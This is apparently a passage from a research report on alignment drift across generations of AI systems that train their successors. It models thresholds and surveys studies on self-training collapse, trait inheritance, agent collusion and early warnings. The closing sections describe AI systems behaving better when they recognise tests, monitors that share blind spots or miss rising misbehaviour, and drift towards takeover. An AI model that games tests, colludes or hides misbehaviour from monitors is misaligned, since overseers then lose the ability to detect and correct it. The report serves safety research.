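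Giving the AI and the person the same reward is the simplest way to satisfy both assumptions, but it makes the result obvious, because whatever is good for one is good for the other. If each side's reward can differ from a shared one by up to κ at each moment, the person may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) in a single step towards autonomy, where γ is the weight given to the next moment relative to the present one. If κ is 1% of the range of possible rewards, this worst-case limit is 4% of the range of possible total rewards. The limits for successive steps add up, so after 25 steps they allow a loss as large as the whole range.

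In the main experiment, two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learned to play the AI and the human in 144 scenarios, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. No people took part. At risky points, the AI player asked 99.4% of the time and the human player oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe points, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. The scenarios specified which points were risky and made joint oversight safe at those points.

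The theorem assumes that incentives are already aligned and shows that delegation alone does not disturb them. It does not estimate k. Because the game never retrains the AI, the theorem also does not cover whether incentives would stay aligned after the system trained a successor. A developer could use the result to divide tasks between people and one generation of AI, but would have to show again that the assumptions hold for the next generation.

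### What automated alignment researchers have achieved

The most direct evidence about k comes from an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed and tested training methods and received scores on three to five benchmarks. A separate check rejected any method that damaged the model's general abilities.

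For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases they reduced the failure in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report a similar result in *A3*, which describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with minimal human intervention.

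Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

The study does not present this as a direct comparison. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents improved theirs over many attempts. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is probably too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero, which suggests that first attempts are often poor whoever makes them. The agents cost about $4 an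 hour and the researchers $150, so the agents' practical advantage may be that a developer can afford more attempts.

These results show that k can be large for a fault that people have already defined and learned to measure, but they do not imply that k is 0.85 overall. If benchmarks of this quality covered a fifth of all faults, removing 85% of those faults would remove 17% of the total. Part of the improvement is also due to u, because people chose or built the benchmarks, and that choice mattered: methods that the agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

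The agents were also far more capable than the models they repaired, most of which had between two and four billion parameters. In a chain of generations, the overseer would usually be the weaker system, so this was a poor test of succession. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier Anthropic project on weak supervision that addressed that situation more directly, but the project's best result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The monitor that checked the agents' code in the August study was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have had the same blind spots as the agents.

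The agents do much worse when no benchmark defines success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents, which also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may have undervalued approaches that differed from their own. Even so, the contrast with the August study fits Carlsmith's expectation that evaluation is what limits delegation. It suggests that k is currently low for faults that nobody has described, since finding them is an open-ended research problem.

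Faults of that kind occur in released models. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic writes that auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, so the next audit should detect it. An automated researcher could probably now help reduce it too, but only because the incidents showed people what to measure.

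Using many agents together may also reduce alignment. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective solutions than single agents, but less aligned ones. An automated alignment programme would be such a team, so tests of individual agents could overestimate k.

### What would make the threshold recede

The broad-basin argument predicts that the human input a chain needs will fall as its overseers improve. In the map with AI-assisted correction, this depends on the ratio of k to b. If R is that ratio and is between 1 and 4, the threshold is

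u = b(2√R − R)

| New error b | AI-assisted correction k | Ratio R | Human input at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.023 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.046 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.083 |

If the overseers improve by a third and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 0.023 to zero. If correction and new error both double, so does the threshold. In the last row, the overseers are a third better than in the first, but the chain needs more than three times as much human input because its successors are harder to align. Overseers must therefore improve faster than each new generation adds error, and a sharp left turn would reverse the trend in a single step.

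A ratio of 4 is also a low standard, because half of the work would be misaligned. To keep the error at 10% without people, k must be about eleven times b. The basin is then as broad as Christiano hoped, and the chain recovers from any error below 90%. If b is 0.05, k must be 0.56. The automated researchers exceeded that success rate on deception benchmarks, but nobody has shown it for faults in general.

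Even a high ratio helps only with faults that the overseers can detect. For other faults, the threshold moves further away only if some correction comes from people, from AI systems with different training, or from tools that work regardless of the values of the system using them. The required ratio also doubles if misaligned overseers sabotage the work instead of just being useless.

Existing studies measure k at a single point, with a strong overseer and a weak target, but the argument is about how the ratio changes from one generation to the next. Researchers could measure this by planting hidden faults in a series of models, having each new model repair a slightly more capable one, and recording whether the share of faults repaired rose faster than the number of faults that training added. If it did over several generations, and for faults unlike those the overseers had practised on,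 developers would have evidence that they could safely reduce human input. A constant repaired share would not be enough if each new generation added more error than the last.

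## Have experiments found such a threshold in trained models?

Instead of estimating the terms of the map, researchers could look for the threshold itself by training chains of models and reducing human input until alignment fails. To show an abrupt loss of the kind a fold produces, an experiment would have to meet three requirements:

- It varies human input across several generations and keeps everything else the same.
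- The error at which the chains settle jumps when human input passes some value. A fast rise within one chain is not enough, because a chain heading for a distant resting point also moves fast at first.
- Restoring the old level of human input does not restore the old error. This hysteresis distinguishes a fold from a curve that is only steep.

### Real and generated data

Studies of models that train on their own output come closest to the first requirement, because the share of real data is easy to change. The theorem of Bertrand and colleagues, mentioned earlier in its simplest form, guarantees a stable fixed point if

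λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

The symbols mean the following:

- λ is the amount of generated data per unit of real data.
- ε is the distance between the real data and the best imitation that this type of model can produce.
- α is how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the model's parameters move away from their best values.
- L is how much the curvature of the fit can differ between neighbouring data points.

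A model that cannot match the data well (large ε) or has a poorly defined optimum (small α) can therefore tolerate less generated data. If Lε/α is 0.25, the condition holds for λ below 0.40, which means that at least 71% of the data must be real. The proof also shows that the multiplier is at most a/(1 − a), where a is the left-hand side of the condition. This limit is 0.33 at λ = 0.2, 0.60 at λ = 0.3 and 1 at λ = 0.4.

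Above λ = 0.4 the limit exceeds 1, but the multiplier may still be below 1. A simple example is a model that learns only the average of a bell-shaped distribution from unlimited data. Its next estimate is a weighted mean of the true average and its current estimate, so the multiplier is λ/(1 + λ). That is 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.8 at λ = 4, where only a fifth of the data is real. The theorem guarantees stability only up to λ = 0.5, but this model is stable at every finite λ. The real share of the data plays the same role as human input u, so the multiplier is 1 − u and there is no threshold as long as some of the data is real.

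In their image experiments, Bertrand and colleagues varied the share of real data and found that quality could diverge when the share was too small. They reused the same real images in every round, so stability did not require fresh ones. But they tested only a few proportions, too few to distinguish a jump from a steep rise, and they did not put the real data back after a model had diverged.

### Keeping old data, or a little real data

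Developers can also keep all earlier data and add to it. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) cites experiments from 2024 in which accumulating real data alongside generated data prevented collapse. A simple calculation shows why this can work. Suppose each generation estimates an average and adds a random error of typical size s. If each generation trains only on its predecessor's output, the expected squared error after n generations is ns². If it trains on everything produced so far, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, and the total is

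s²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

With accumulation, the error after ten generations is 1.55s² instead of 10s², and it never exceeds 1.65s², even though the original data's share of the total shrinks towards zero. Accumulation limits the damage from new error but does not remove error that has already entered the average.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, according to later analyses, the severity of such collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training.

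In the best-known experiment with language models, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small model on its own text, keeping either none or 10% of the original data. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose sharply within one generation and then levelled off. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) reanalyses the results and calls the bend in this curve a phase-transition signature, because the bend at generation 2 was 22.6 times its later average with no original data and 16.7 times with 10%.

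A straight-line map produces the same shape. With a multiplier of 0.2, a chain covers 80% of the distance to its resting point in the first generation, and the bend at generation 2 is about 28 times the average bend over the next seven generations. The curve shows that the chains settled quickly, but not that a threshold separates the two levels of original data. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that training length may also explain part of the difference between the chains, because those with 10% original data trained for ten passes over the data in each generation and the others for five.

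Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, ran a similar comparison with GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters. The perplexities were:

| Generation | No real text | 10% real text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 50.1 | 33.8 |
| 6 | 102.5 | 33.3 |
| 8 | 156.4 | 30.8 |
| 10 | 208.0 | 29.7 |

A small amount of real text was enough to keep the chain near its starting point. Without it, perplexity rose by about 25 to 28 in every generation after the fourth. In a straight-line map without growth, error likewise rises by a constant amount when u is zero and settles when u is positive. The difference between the chains can therefore be explained without a threshold between 0% and 10%. Short experiments can mislead, since the chain without real text looked better after two generations.

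Zhang's results on a second data set, of simple children's stories, look more like a jump. Final perplexity was about 11 when a setting for exposure to generated text was 0.27, about 14 at 0.50, and more than 100 million on average at 0.89. No run tested a value between 0.50 and 0.89, and results at 0.89 varied enormously between runs, so the transition could be sudden or merely steep.

Zhang also tried to repair models from different stages of one collapsing chain, which is the closest any of these studies comes to testing for hysteresis. A weak repair, with 0.5% real text and 400 training steps, brought perplexity to 64 for the generation 2 model but only to 124 for the generation 8 model. A strong repair, with 10% real text and 1,600 steps, brought perplexity to between 37 and 41 for every model.

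The later models were harder to repair, but this does not establish hysteresis, because a larger displacement can take longer to repair even when recovery is eventually complete. For example, if each generation multiplied the displacement by 0.9, five generations would reduce a displacement of 0.10 to 0.06 and one of 0.40 to 0.24, and both would eventually vanish. To show hysteresis, Zhang would have needed to continue the weak repair until perplexity stopped changing, then compare the result with a chain that had received 0.5% real text from the start. The strong repair also changed both the amount of real text and the length of training, so their effects cannot be separated.

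All these experiments measure the quality of text or images, and a model can write well and still have bad values.

### Agents that learn from their own history

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit claim to have found a threshold in alignment. It describes a "phase transition" in which an AI agent stops following its training and starts following whatever its environment rewards.

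In their first test, Han and colleagues used versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, that they had trained to use a coding tool when appropriate. Each version solved mathematics problems either by reasoning directly, which lost it 0.2 units, or with the tool, which lost it 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on a simple problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The researchers let each version work through up to five simple problems, then tested it on hard ones with the record of the simple problems still in its prompt.

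The version trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, changed most. Its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%, and its tool use fell steadily:

| Simple problems in the record | Tool use on hard problems | Constant loss of 21% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| 1 | 41.4% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 35.4% |
| 3 | 26.8% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 22.3% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 17.2% | 17.2% |

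The last column shows the predictions of a straight-line map with a multiplier of 0.79, which stay within four percentage points of the measurements. The measurements show fast drift and no sign of a bifurcation. The paper places the steepest fall for the Qwen models between the second and third steps, but its figures show it earlier for all three versions. GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model in the same test, dropped from 58.6% to 47.8% after one simple problem and then hardly changed.

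The change is also reversible. Only the record in the prompt differs between steps, and the model's weights stay the same, so deleting the record restores the original behaviour. A successor inherits the change only if a developer trains it on the agent's output.

The second test does contain a tipping point. Eight agents chose whether to collude, and collusion succeeded if at least t of them took part. Success multiplied each colluder's capital by 1.2, and failure multiplied it by 0.8. Agents that did not collude kept what they had. Collusion spread over the three rounds when t was 2 or 4 and declined, often almost to zero, when t was 6 or 8.

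The payoffs explain the pattern. Colluding is worthwhile on average if it succeeds more than half the time. If the other seven agents each collude independently with the same probability, that probability must exceed 9% for t = 2, 36% for t = 4, 64% for t = 6 and 91% for t = 8 for collusion to be worthwhile. Each value is the boundary between two basins of attraction, one where everybody colludes and one where nobody does.

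With t = 4, training against collusion reduced its initial rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with one method and to 35.7% with GRPO. The GRPO agents therefore started very close to the tipping point, where chance can decide the outcome. In the run the paper describes in detail, five of the eight GRPO agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

This is good evidence that language models respond to a tipping point when their incentives contain one. But the experimenters wrote the threshold into the rules, and they varied the difficulty of collusion, not human oversight. They also did not raise t after collusion was established, which would have tested whether it persisted.

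*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of self-improvement, in which Qwen3-8B revised its own answers for up to 20 cycles. A drift index measured how far each answer had moved from the first one in meaning, overall distribution, structure and vocabulary. Across 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, the average index was between 0.32 and 0.35, below an alarm level of 0.44.

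Sahoo and colleagues chose that alarm level because it best separated answers that people had labelled as drifting from the rest. The process need not change at that level, so it is not a threshold in the dynamical sense. A run also stopped if its index passed the alarm level, which partly explains the low averages. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, so it is hard to know how often the process had a resting point. As in the tool-use test, revision happened through prompts, and the paper describes no retraining.

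### Traits that pass from model to model

Research on subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data that never mention it, does involve training one model on another's output. Cloud and colleagues, for example, used number sequences to pass on a fondness for cats. People who filter training data for visible faults would miss such a trait, so their filtering would add nothing to u for this kind of error.

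Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits between different base models. In their theory, starting from the same weights helps because training on the teacher's output then moves the student's weights in a similar direction to the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that shared initial weights are required.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that they are not. They trained many students on number sequences and counted those whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every comparison student:

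| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The increases are percentage-point changes in the probability that the student names the animal. Transfer therefore does not require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer when they trained all of a model's weights, which counts against the claim that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. Most of their detailed work used models with 160 million parameters. The strongest transfer between different models often required so much training that the student's general language ability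 declined.

These results suggest that a developer could weaken inheritance in a chain of AI systems by training each generation from a different base model. But they cover only one step, so they cannot show whether a trait would fade or grow over many steps.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a trait through ten generations of models. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer owls. Each copy then continued number sequences, a filter removed everything except digits and punctuation, and the next generation trained on what was left. All three chains still had the preference at the end. The models mentioned owls in every answer at the start, in 55.6% of answers after one generation and in 21.1% after ten.

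After the first step, the average multiplier was about 0.90. If the trait kept fading at that rate, models would mention owls in about 7% of answers after twenty generations. But the data do not rule out a floor near 20%, where a small part of the trait would persist indefinitely. Vo and colleagues chose the starting teachers for two of the three chains because an unusually large share of those teachers' output passed the filter, so other chains might lose the trait sooner.

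The trait faded in this experiment even though nobody corrected it, probably because each generation began as a fresh copy of the original model, which had no preference for owls, and learned only part of its predecessor's preference. Vo and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Roe and colleagues, who also restarted from the original model each time. Seven traits faded or held steady, except in rare runs where one grew stronger and the quality of the writing declined. Restarting from the original model can thus correct a fault without human attention, but it would help less if that model already had the fault.

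A low measured level may also be misleading. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes each conversation, the models from generation ten never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted towards the trait on every test question.

### A safe state that training does not preserve

The opposite result comes from self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher and each new model continues from its predecessor's weights. The teacher is given an extra piece of text, and the student learns to answer as the teacher does, but without being given that text. The updated student then becomes the next teacher.

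In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) applied this method to 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely. The extra text was harmless, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". With "Excellent", compliance with unseen harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B. When the extra text was an instruction not to help, compliance fell or stayed about the same.

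Feedback from a simulated user who praised the refusals also raised Qwen3's compliance, to as much as 64%. Harmless requests that the researchers selected for their predicted influence on the model raised compliance to between 53% and 83%, while randomly chosen harmless requests had no such effect. On a second benchmark, which scores how harmful the answers are, the selected requests produced much smaller increases, and one of the increases for Qwen3 was not statistically significant.

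In terms of the map, the safe state was not a resting point of this training process, because small changes grew from round to round. But each round was a small update to one model, much shorter than a generation in which developers build a new system. The published figures also come from the stage of training with the highest misalignment scores, so they show how far the models drifted, not where they would have settled. Most importantly, no experiment varied the amount of human correction, so the results show what can happen without it but not how much would have prevented the loss.

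Training with little human input does not always have this effect. In *SIGMA* (2026), a model writes its own training scenarios and marking criteria from a written specification of how it should behave, and training on them improves alignment. The human input is small, but it determines what counts as good behaviour. The study does not repeat the process over a chain of successors, so it does not show whether the improvement would last.

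Successive releases of commercial models offer real but uncontrolled evidence of changes between generations. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared earlier and later releases from four model families. Attacks meant to elicit harmful answers succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models (by 8% and 10%) and less often on the newer Pixtral and Qwen models (by 7% and 5%). The companies changed many things between releases, and the comparison does not measure how much human correction each model received.

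Theory on this question is more developed than experiment. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) derives distinct phases for chains in which each model learns from the previous one. *Information-Theoretic Reliability–Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (2026) finds that such chains can decay, stay stable or improve, depending on the strength of alignment and the student model's initial state. *Entropy Collapse* proves that diversity is lost abruptly in the class of feedback models it studies. These results suggest what experiments could look for, but they depend on equations that nobody has fitted to a chain of models under varying human oversight.

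### The missing experiment

A test for such a threshold would need to train several successive models, vary how much people correct them and measure the models' values. None of these studies does all three, and no other published study appears to. Such an experiment is feasible with small models.

The researchers would first give a model a measurable fault, such as flattering the user. In each generation, the current model would write and grade training examples for the next, and people would correct a fixed share of them. That share would differ between chains of models, perhaps 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, while the amount of training stayed the same. Once the error rates had settled, the researchers would look for a jump in error between neighbouring shares. They would then raise the share step by step in the chains that had failed and check whether the error at each step matched the error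 in the chain that had used that share from the start.

A second set of chains would use a fixed, trusted model as the grader. If abrupt loss occurs because AI-assisted correction weakens as the graders become misaligned, the loss should no longer be abrupt in these chains. Without this comparison, researchers could not tell whether a jump had some other cause, such as a general collapse in the quality of the training data.

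The main difficulty is that chains settle very slowly near a fold. Researchers could save time by starting two chains at different errors, giving them the same human input, and measuring whether the gap between them grows or shrinks. In the earlier map with AI-assisted correction, with b = 0.05, k = 0.15 and u = 0.03, the edge of the basin is at an error of 0.76. Chains that start at 0.60 and 0.90 would be at 0.57 and 1 after eight generations, so the gap would grow from 0.30 to 0.43. With a trusted grader that works equally well at every level of error, the same chains would be at 0.34 and 0.40, and the gap would shrink to about 0.06.

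A growing gap would be evidence of two basins, but the researchers would need several chains of each kind to rule out chance. They would also have to repeat the test with larger differences in ability between each model and its graders, because a level of human input that keeps a chain of equally capable models stable could be too low when each model is more capable than the last.

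## Could an approaching threshold be detected in advance?

Without such an experiment, a developer would have to look for signs of a threshold in the record of its own models. The most widely studied sign is *critical slowing down*, in which a stable state recovers from small disturbances more and more slowly as it nears a bifurcation. Slower recovery shows up in ordinary measurements, so an observer can look for it without knowing the system's equations. However, AI development will not produce enough generations for this to work well, and the error becomes harder to measure as oversight weakens. More direct measurements are possible, but some would arrive late.

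### How slower recovery appears in a record

Let d be the distance between a generation's error and the resting error. Near the resting point, the transmission map multiplies d by the multiplier m, and chance adds a random error w with variance s²:

d(next) = md + w

The random error is unrelated to d, so the variances add. If V is the long-run variance of d, then V = m²V + s², which gives

V = s²/(1 − m²)

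The correlation between one generation and the next is m, because md is the only part of d(next) that depends on d. Statisticians call this the lag-1 autocorrelation, and *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes it as a measure of a system's short-term memory. As m approaches 1, so does the correlation, and the variance grows without limit.

In the map with AI-assisted correction, with b = 0.05 and k = 0.15, the signals change as follows:

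| Human input u | Correlation between generations | Variance as a multiple of s² | Generations to recover from half of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.03 | 0.95 | 10.5 | 14 |
| 0.025 | 0.98 | 20 | 27 |

Much of the decline in 1 − m comes late, because near a fold it shrinks only with the square root of the distance to the threshold. When human input has fallen from 0.05 to 0.03, it has covered three quarters of the distance to the threshold at 0.023, but 1 − m has only halved.

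### The record in ecology and climate science

Scheffer and colleagues made the general case for these signals in *Nature* in 2009. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) notes that researchers came to consider them "universal" precursors of tipping. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) offers some support from the distant past, reporting that autocorrelation increased before eight well-known climate transitions.

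Records that end in a transition can't show how often the same signals appear when no transition is coming. They can also suggest that a threshold was approaching when none was. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) considers stable systems that collapse by chance. Just before the collapse, the system has wandered unusually far from its resting state, which raises both the variance and the autocorrelation. Someone who studies only the collapsed systems will therefore find warning signals in some of them.

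Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured how often the signals fail. They used three records: a simulated population heading for collapse, a laboratory population of water fleas, and an ice-core record of a past glaciation. They fitted two equations to each record, one for a stable system and one for a system approaching a fold, and simulated each equation 500 times. They then tested how well a rising trend in variance distinguished the two sets of simulations. They compared this with a method that fits both equations to a record and determines which explains it better.

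If stable systems may cause a false alarm 5% of the time, the two methods catch the following shares of approaching collapses:

| Record | Number of readings | Rising variance | Comparing fitted equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Glaciation | 121 | 5% | 100% |

For two of the three records, rising variance did no better than an alarm that goes off at random. An observer who relied on variance to catch 90% of collapses would also get false alarms in 49% of stable systems for the first record, 81% for the second and 93% for the third. Comparing fitted equations instead would reduce the third figure to zero but raise the first to 55%. The tests also favoured the methods, because the simulated systems obeyed the equations that the methods assume.

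A developer would have to consider how common thresholds are when interpreting such an alarm. If one chain in ten is approaching a threshold and the alarm performs as variance did on the simulated population, a warning raises the probability that a chain is approaching a threshold from 10% to 36%. The absence of a warning lowers it only to 8%, which provides almost no reassurance.

Field data have not settled how common thresholds are in ecosystems. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites an extensive meta-analysis in which threshold-type responses were rarely detectable. Thresholds may be rare, or the data may have been too poor to reveal them, since few records are long enough and of high enough quality.

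### The dispute over dating an Atlantic collapse

The best-known recent use of these signals concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm surface water north. Continuous monitoring began only in 2004, so *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used sea temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute. It subtracted twice the global average from the temperature of a region in the North Atlantic to remove the effect of general warming.

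Variance and autocorrelation both rose above their earlier range around 1970 and stayed there. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen then assumed that the circulation had been moving towards a fold at a constant rate since 1924, and estimated that it would reach the fold in 2065, with a 95% confidence interval from 2037 to 2109. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of substitute. When they subtracted the global average once instead of twice, the estimate moved to 2123 and the interval to 2075–2288.

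*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) tested this method and two others on a simulated system that could not tip, but whose average drifted and whose random disturbances became more persistent over time. The Ditlevsens' method gave a tipping date every time. A method that extrapolates autocorrelation gave a date in about three quarters of cases, and a method that allows for changes in the disturbances gave a date in about half.

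The predicted dates can also be wrong when a fold really is approaching. More persistent disturbances made the Ditlevsens' method predict tipping too early, and measurements that became more accurate over time made it predict tipping too late. All three methods assume that conditions change at a constant rate, so they gave wrong dates when the change slowed down. All these problems would probably arise with a chain of AI models, because developers keep improving their audits and human input is unlikely to fall steadily.

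Ben-Yami and colleagues object mainly to the dates. They accept that past observations can provide evidence about whether a system is losing stability. But even that evidence requires long records. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years of warning in a detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) found that the statistical signals before another simulated collapse depended on which stretch of the record was analysed.

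Van Westen and colleagues instead propose monitoring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic, a signal based on the mechanism of collapse. The counterpart in a chain of AI systems would be how quickly AI-assisted correction weakens as the overseers become misaligned. A developer could measure this with the tests of deliberately misaligned overseers suggested earlier.

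Whether an observer sees a warning also depends on which quantity they track. Lohmann points out that the strength of the circulation, the most obvious measure of its health, shows no warning before collapse in several models. Slowing down may affect only some of a system's variables. Similarly, an average misbehaviour rate could look steady while one kind of fault, such as a tendency to grade dishonestly, took longer and longer to subside.

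### Losses without a warning and warnings without a jump

*Early warning signals* (2013) separates the problem of detecting a signal from the problem of knowing which systems should produce one. Critical slowing down requires a stable state that weakens gradually enough for someone to observe it. Boettiger and Hastings list three cases in which this condition fails:

- A large outside disturbance pushes the system out of its basin. In a chain of AI systems, this might be a contaminated data set.
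- An unlucky series of small disturbances does the same, which is noise-induced tipping.
- Conditions cross the threshold too quickly or unevenly to leave a trend. In the map, a new training method that raised b from 0.05 to 0.07 in one generation would remove the aligned state at u = 0.05, and until then the multiplier would have stayed at 0.90.

Rate-induced tipping is another exception, because a stable state exists throughout and need not weaken. Rapid change can also make an ordinary fold harder to detect in advance. Lohmann simulated a system that crossed a fold fairly quickly and averaged 10,000 runs. The variance and autocorrelation rose sharply only long after the system had passed the fold. In single runs, where an observer must estimate both from a moving window, the increase was much smaller.

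Some transitions produce the opposite signal. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) describes systems in which a changing parameter compresses the basin of attraction. The sides of the basin become steeper, so the system returns to its resting state faster, and variance and autocorrelation fall. Before a flip bifurcation, where correction overshoots, the formulas above predict a mixed signal. At m = −0.9, the variance is as large as at m = 0.9, but the correlation between generations is −0.9.

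Slowing down can also occur when no abrupt loss is coming. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) finds that autocorrelation rises before fold, transcritical and pitchfork transitions, and that the last two are virtually indistinguishable by this measure. In the straight-line map from the start of the report, which has no jump, cutting human input from 0.30 to 0.22 still raises the multiplier from 0.875 to 0.975. A rising multiplier therefore indicates that correction is getting weaker, but not what will happen when it fails.

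Lohmann calls this a catch-22. The signals are attractive because observers can detect them without a detailed model of the system, but observers need such a model to tell whether a collapse or a minor change is coming.

### How many generations it would take

A record of n generations gives an estimate of the multiplier with a standard error of about

√((1 − m²)/n)

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its multiplier is 0.82 (the value at u = 0.10) or 0.90 (the value at u = 0.05). To separate the two by two standard errors, it needs a standard error of 0.04. If m is halfway between them, reaching that precision takes about 160 generations, or 80 years at EleutherAI's assumed rate of one major release every six months. This assumes that the developer already knows one of the two multipliers. If it has to measure both, it needs about 320 generations under each set of conditions.

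Ten generations would give a standard error of 0.14 at m = 0.90. Two standard errors on either side span 0.62 to 1.18, so the record would be consistent with both a chain that recovers rapidly and one that has no stable state. Estimates from short records also tend to be too low, which makes a chain look safer than it is.

The chain might not last long enough either. In the earlier example, where human input starts at 0.05 and falls by 0.001 per generation, the aligned state disappears in the 27th generation. Even a developer that measured the error perfectly in every generation would have only 27 readings by then, and the multiplier would have been changing throughout.

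Variance may be a slightly better guide than autocorrelation. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculate that detecting the rise in autocorrelation takes about 75 years of data when detecting the rise in variance takes 50. But variance also depends on the size of the random errors. Halving human input from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the variance by about 70%, but a 31% increase in the typical random error would have the same effect even if the multiplier didn't change. New training methods could easily cause an increase of that size.

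More frequent audits would not solve the problem. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula for variance gives the required record as a length of time, not a number of readings. Auditing one model a hundred times measures that model's error more accurately but gives no further information about what the next generation will inherit.

### When the instrument weakens too

Unlike a thermometer in the ocean, an audit of AI systems can become less accurate as the thing it measures changes, because AI systems help to build and run the audit. If the true misbehaviour rate doubles from 5% to 10% while the fraction that monitors catch halves from 50% to 25%, the observed rate stays at 2.5%.

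EleutherAI gives an extreme example of conditions that could produce today's figures. If leakage were 0.47 and monitors caught only about 7% of misbehaviour, the observed rate would still be about 2.5%, but almost 40% of AI labour would already be uncooperative. That share could then rise smoothly towards full takeover without any clear sign in the observed rate. EleutherAI does not consider this plausible, because its lowest estimate of the fraction of misbehaviour that monitors catch today is 30%.

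Monitoring flaws also distort the statistics used to detect slowing down. If monitors catch a smaller share of misbehaviour over time, the observed fluctuations shrink. A fall in that share from 50% to 38% would cancel the rise in variance that occurs as the multiplier goes from 0.82 to 0.90. Random audit errors lower the measured correlation between generations. If the variance of these errors is a tenth of the true variance, a multiplier of 0.90 looks like 0.82.

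AI systems might also behave better when they recognise a test. The trend would still be informative if every generation did this to the same extent, but if more capable generations did it more often, measured misbehaviour could fall while actual misbehaviour rose. Small differences in test conditions can hide a trait without any deception, as the missing system prompt did in Vo and colleagues' owl experiment. Tests can also exaggerate a problem, as Google DeepMind's less natural scenarios may have done.

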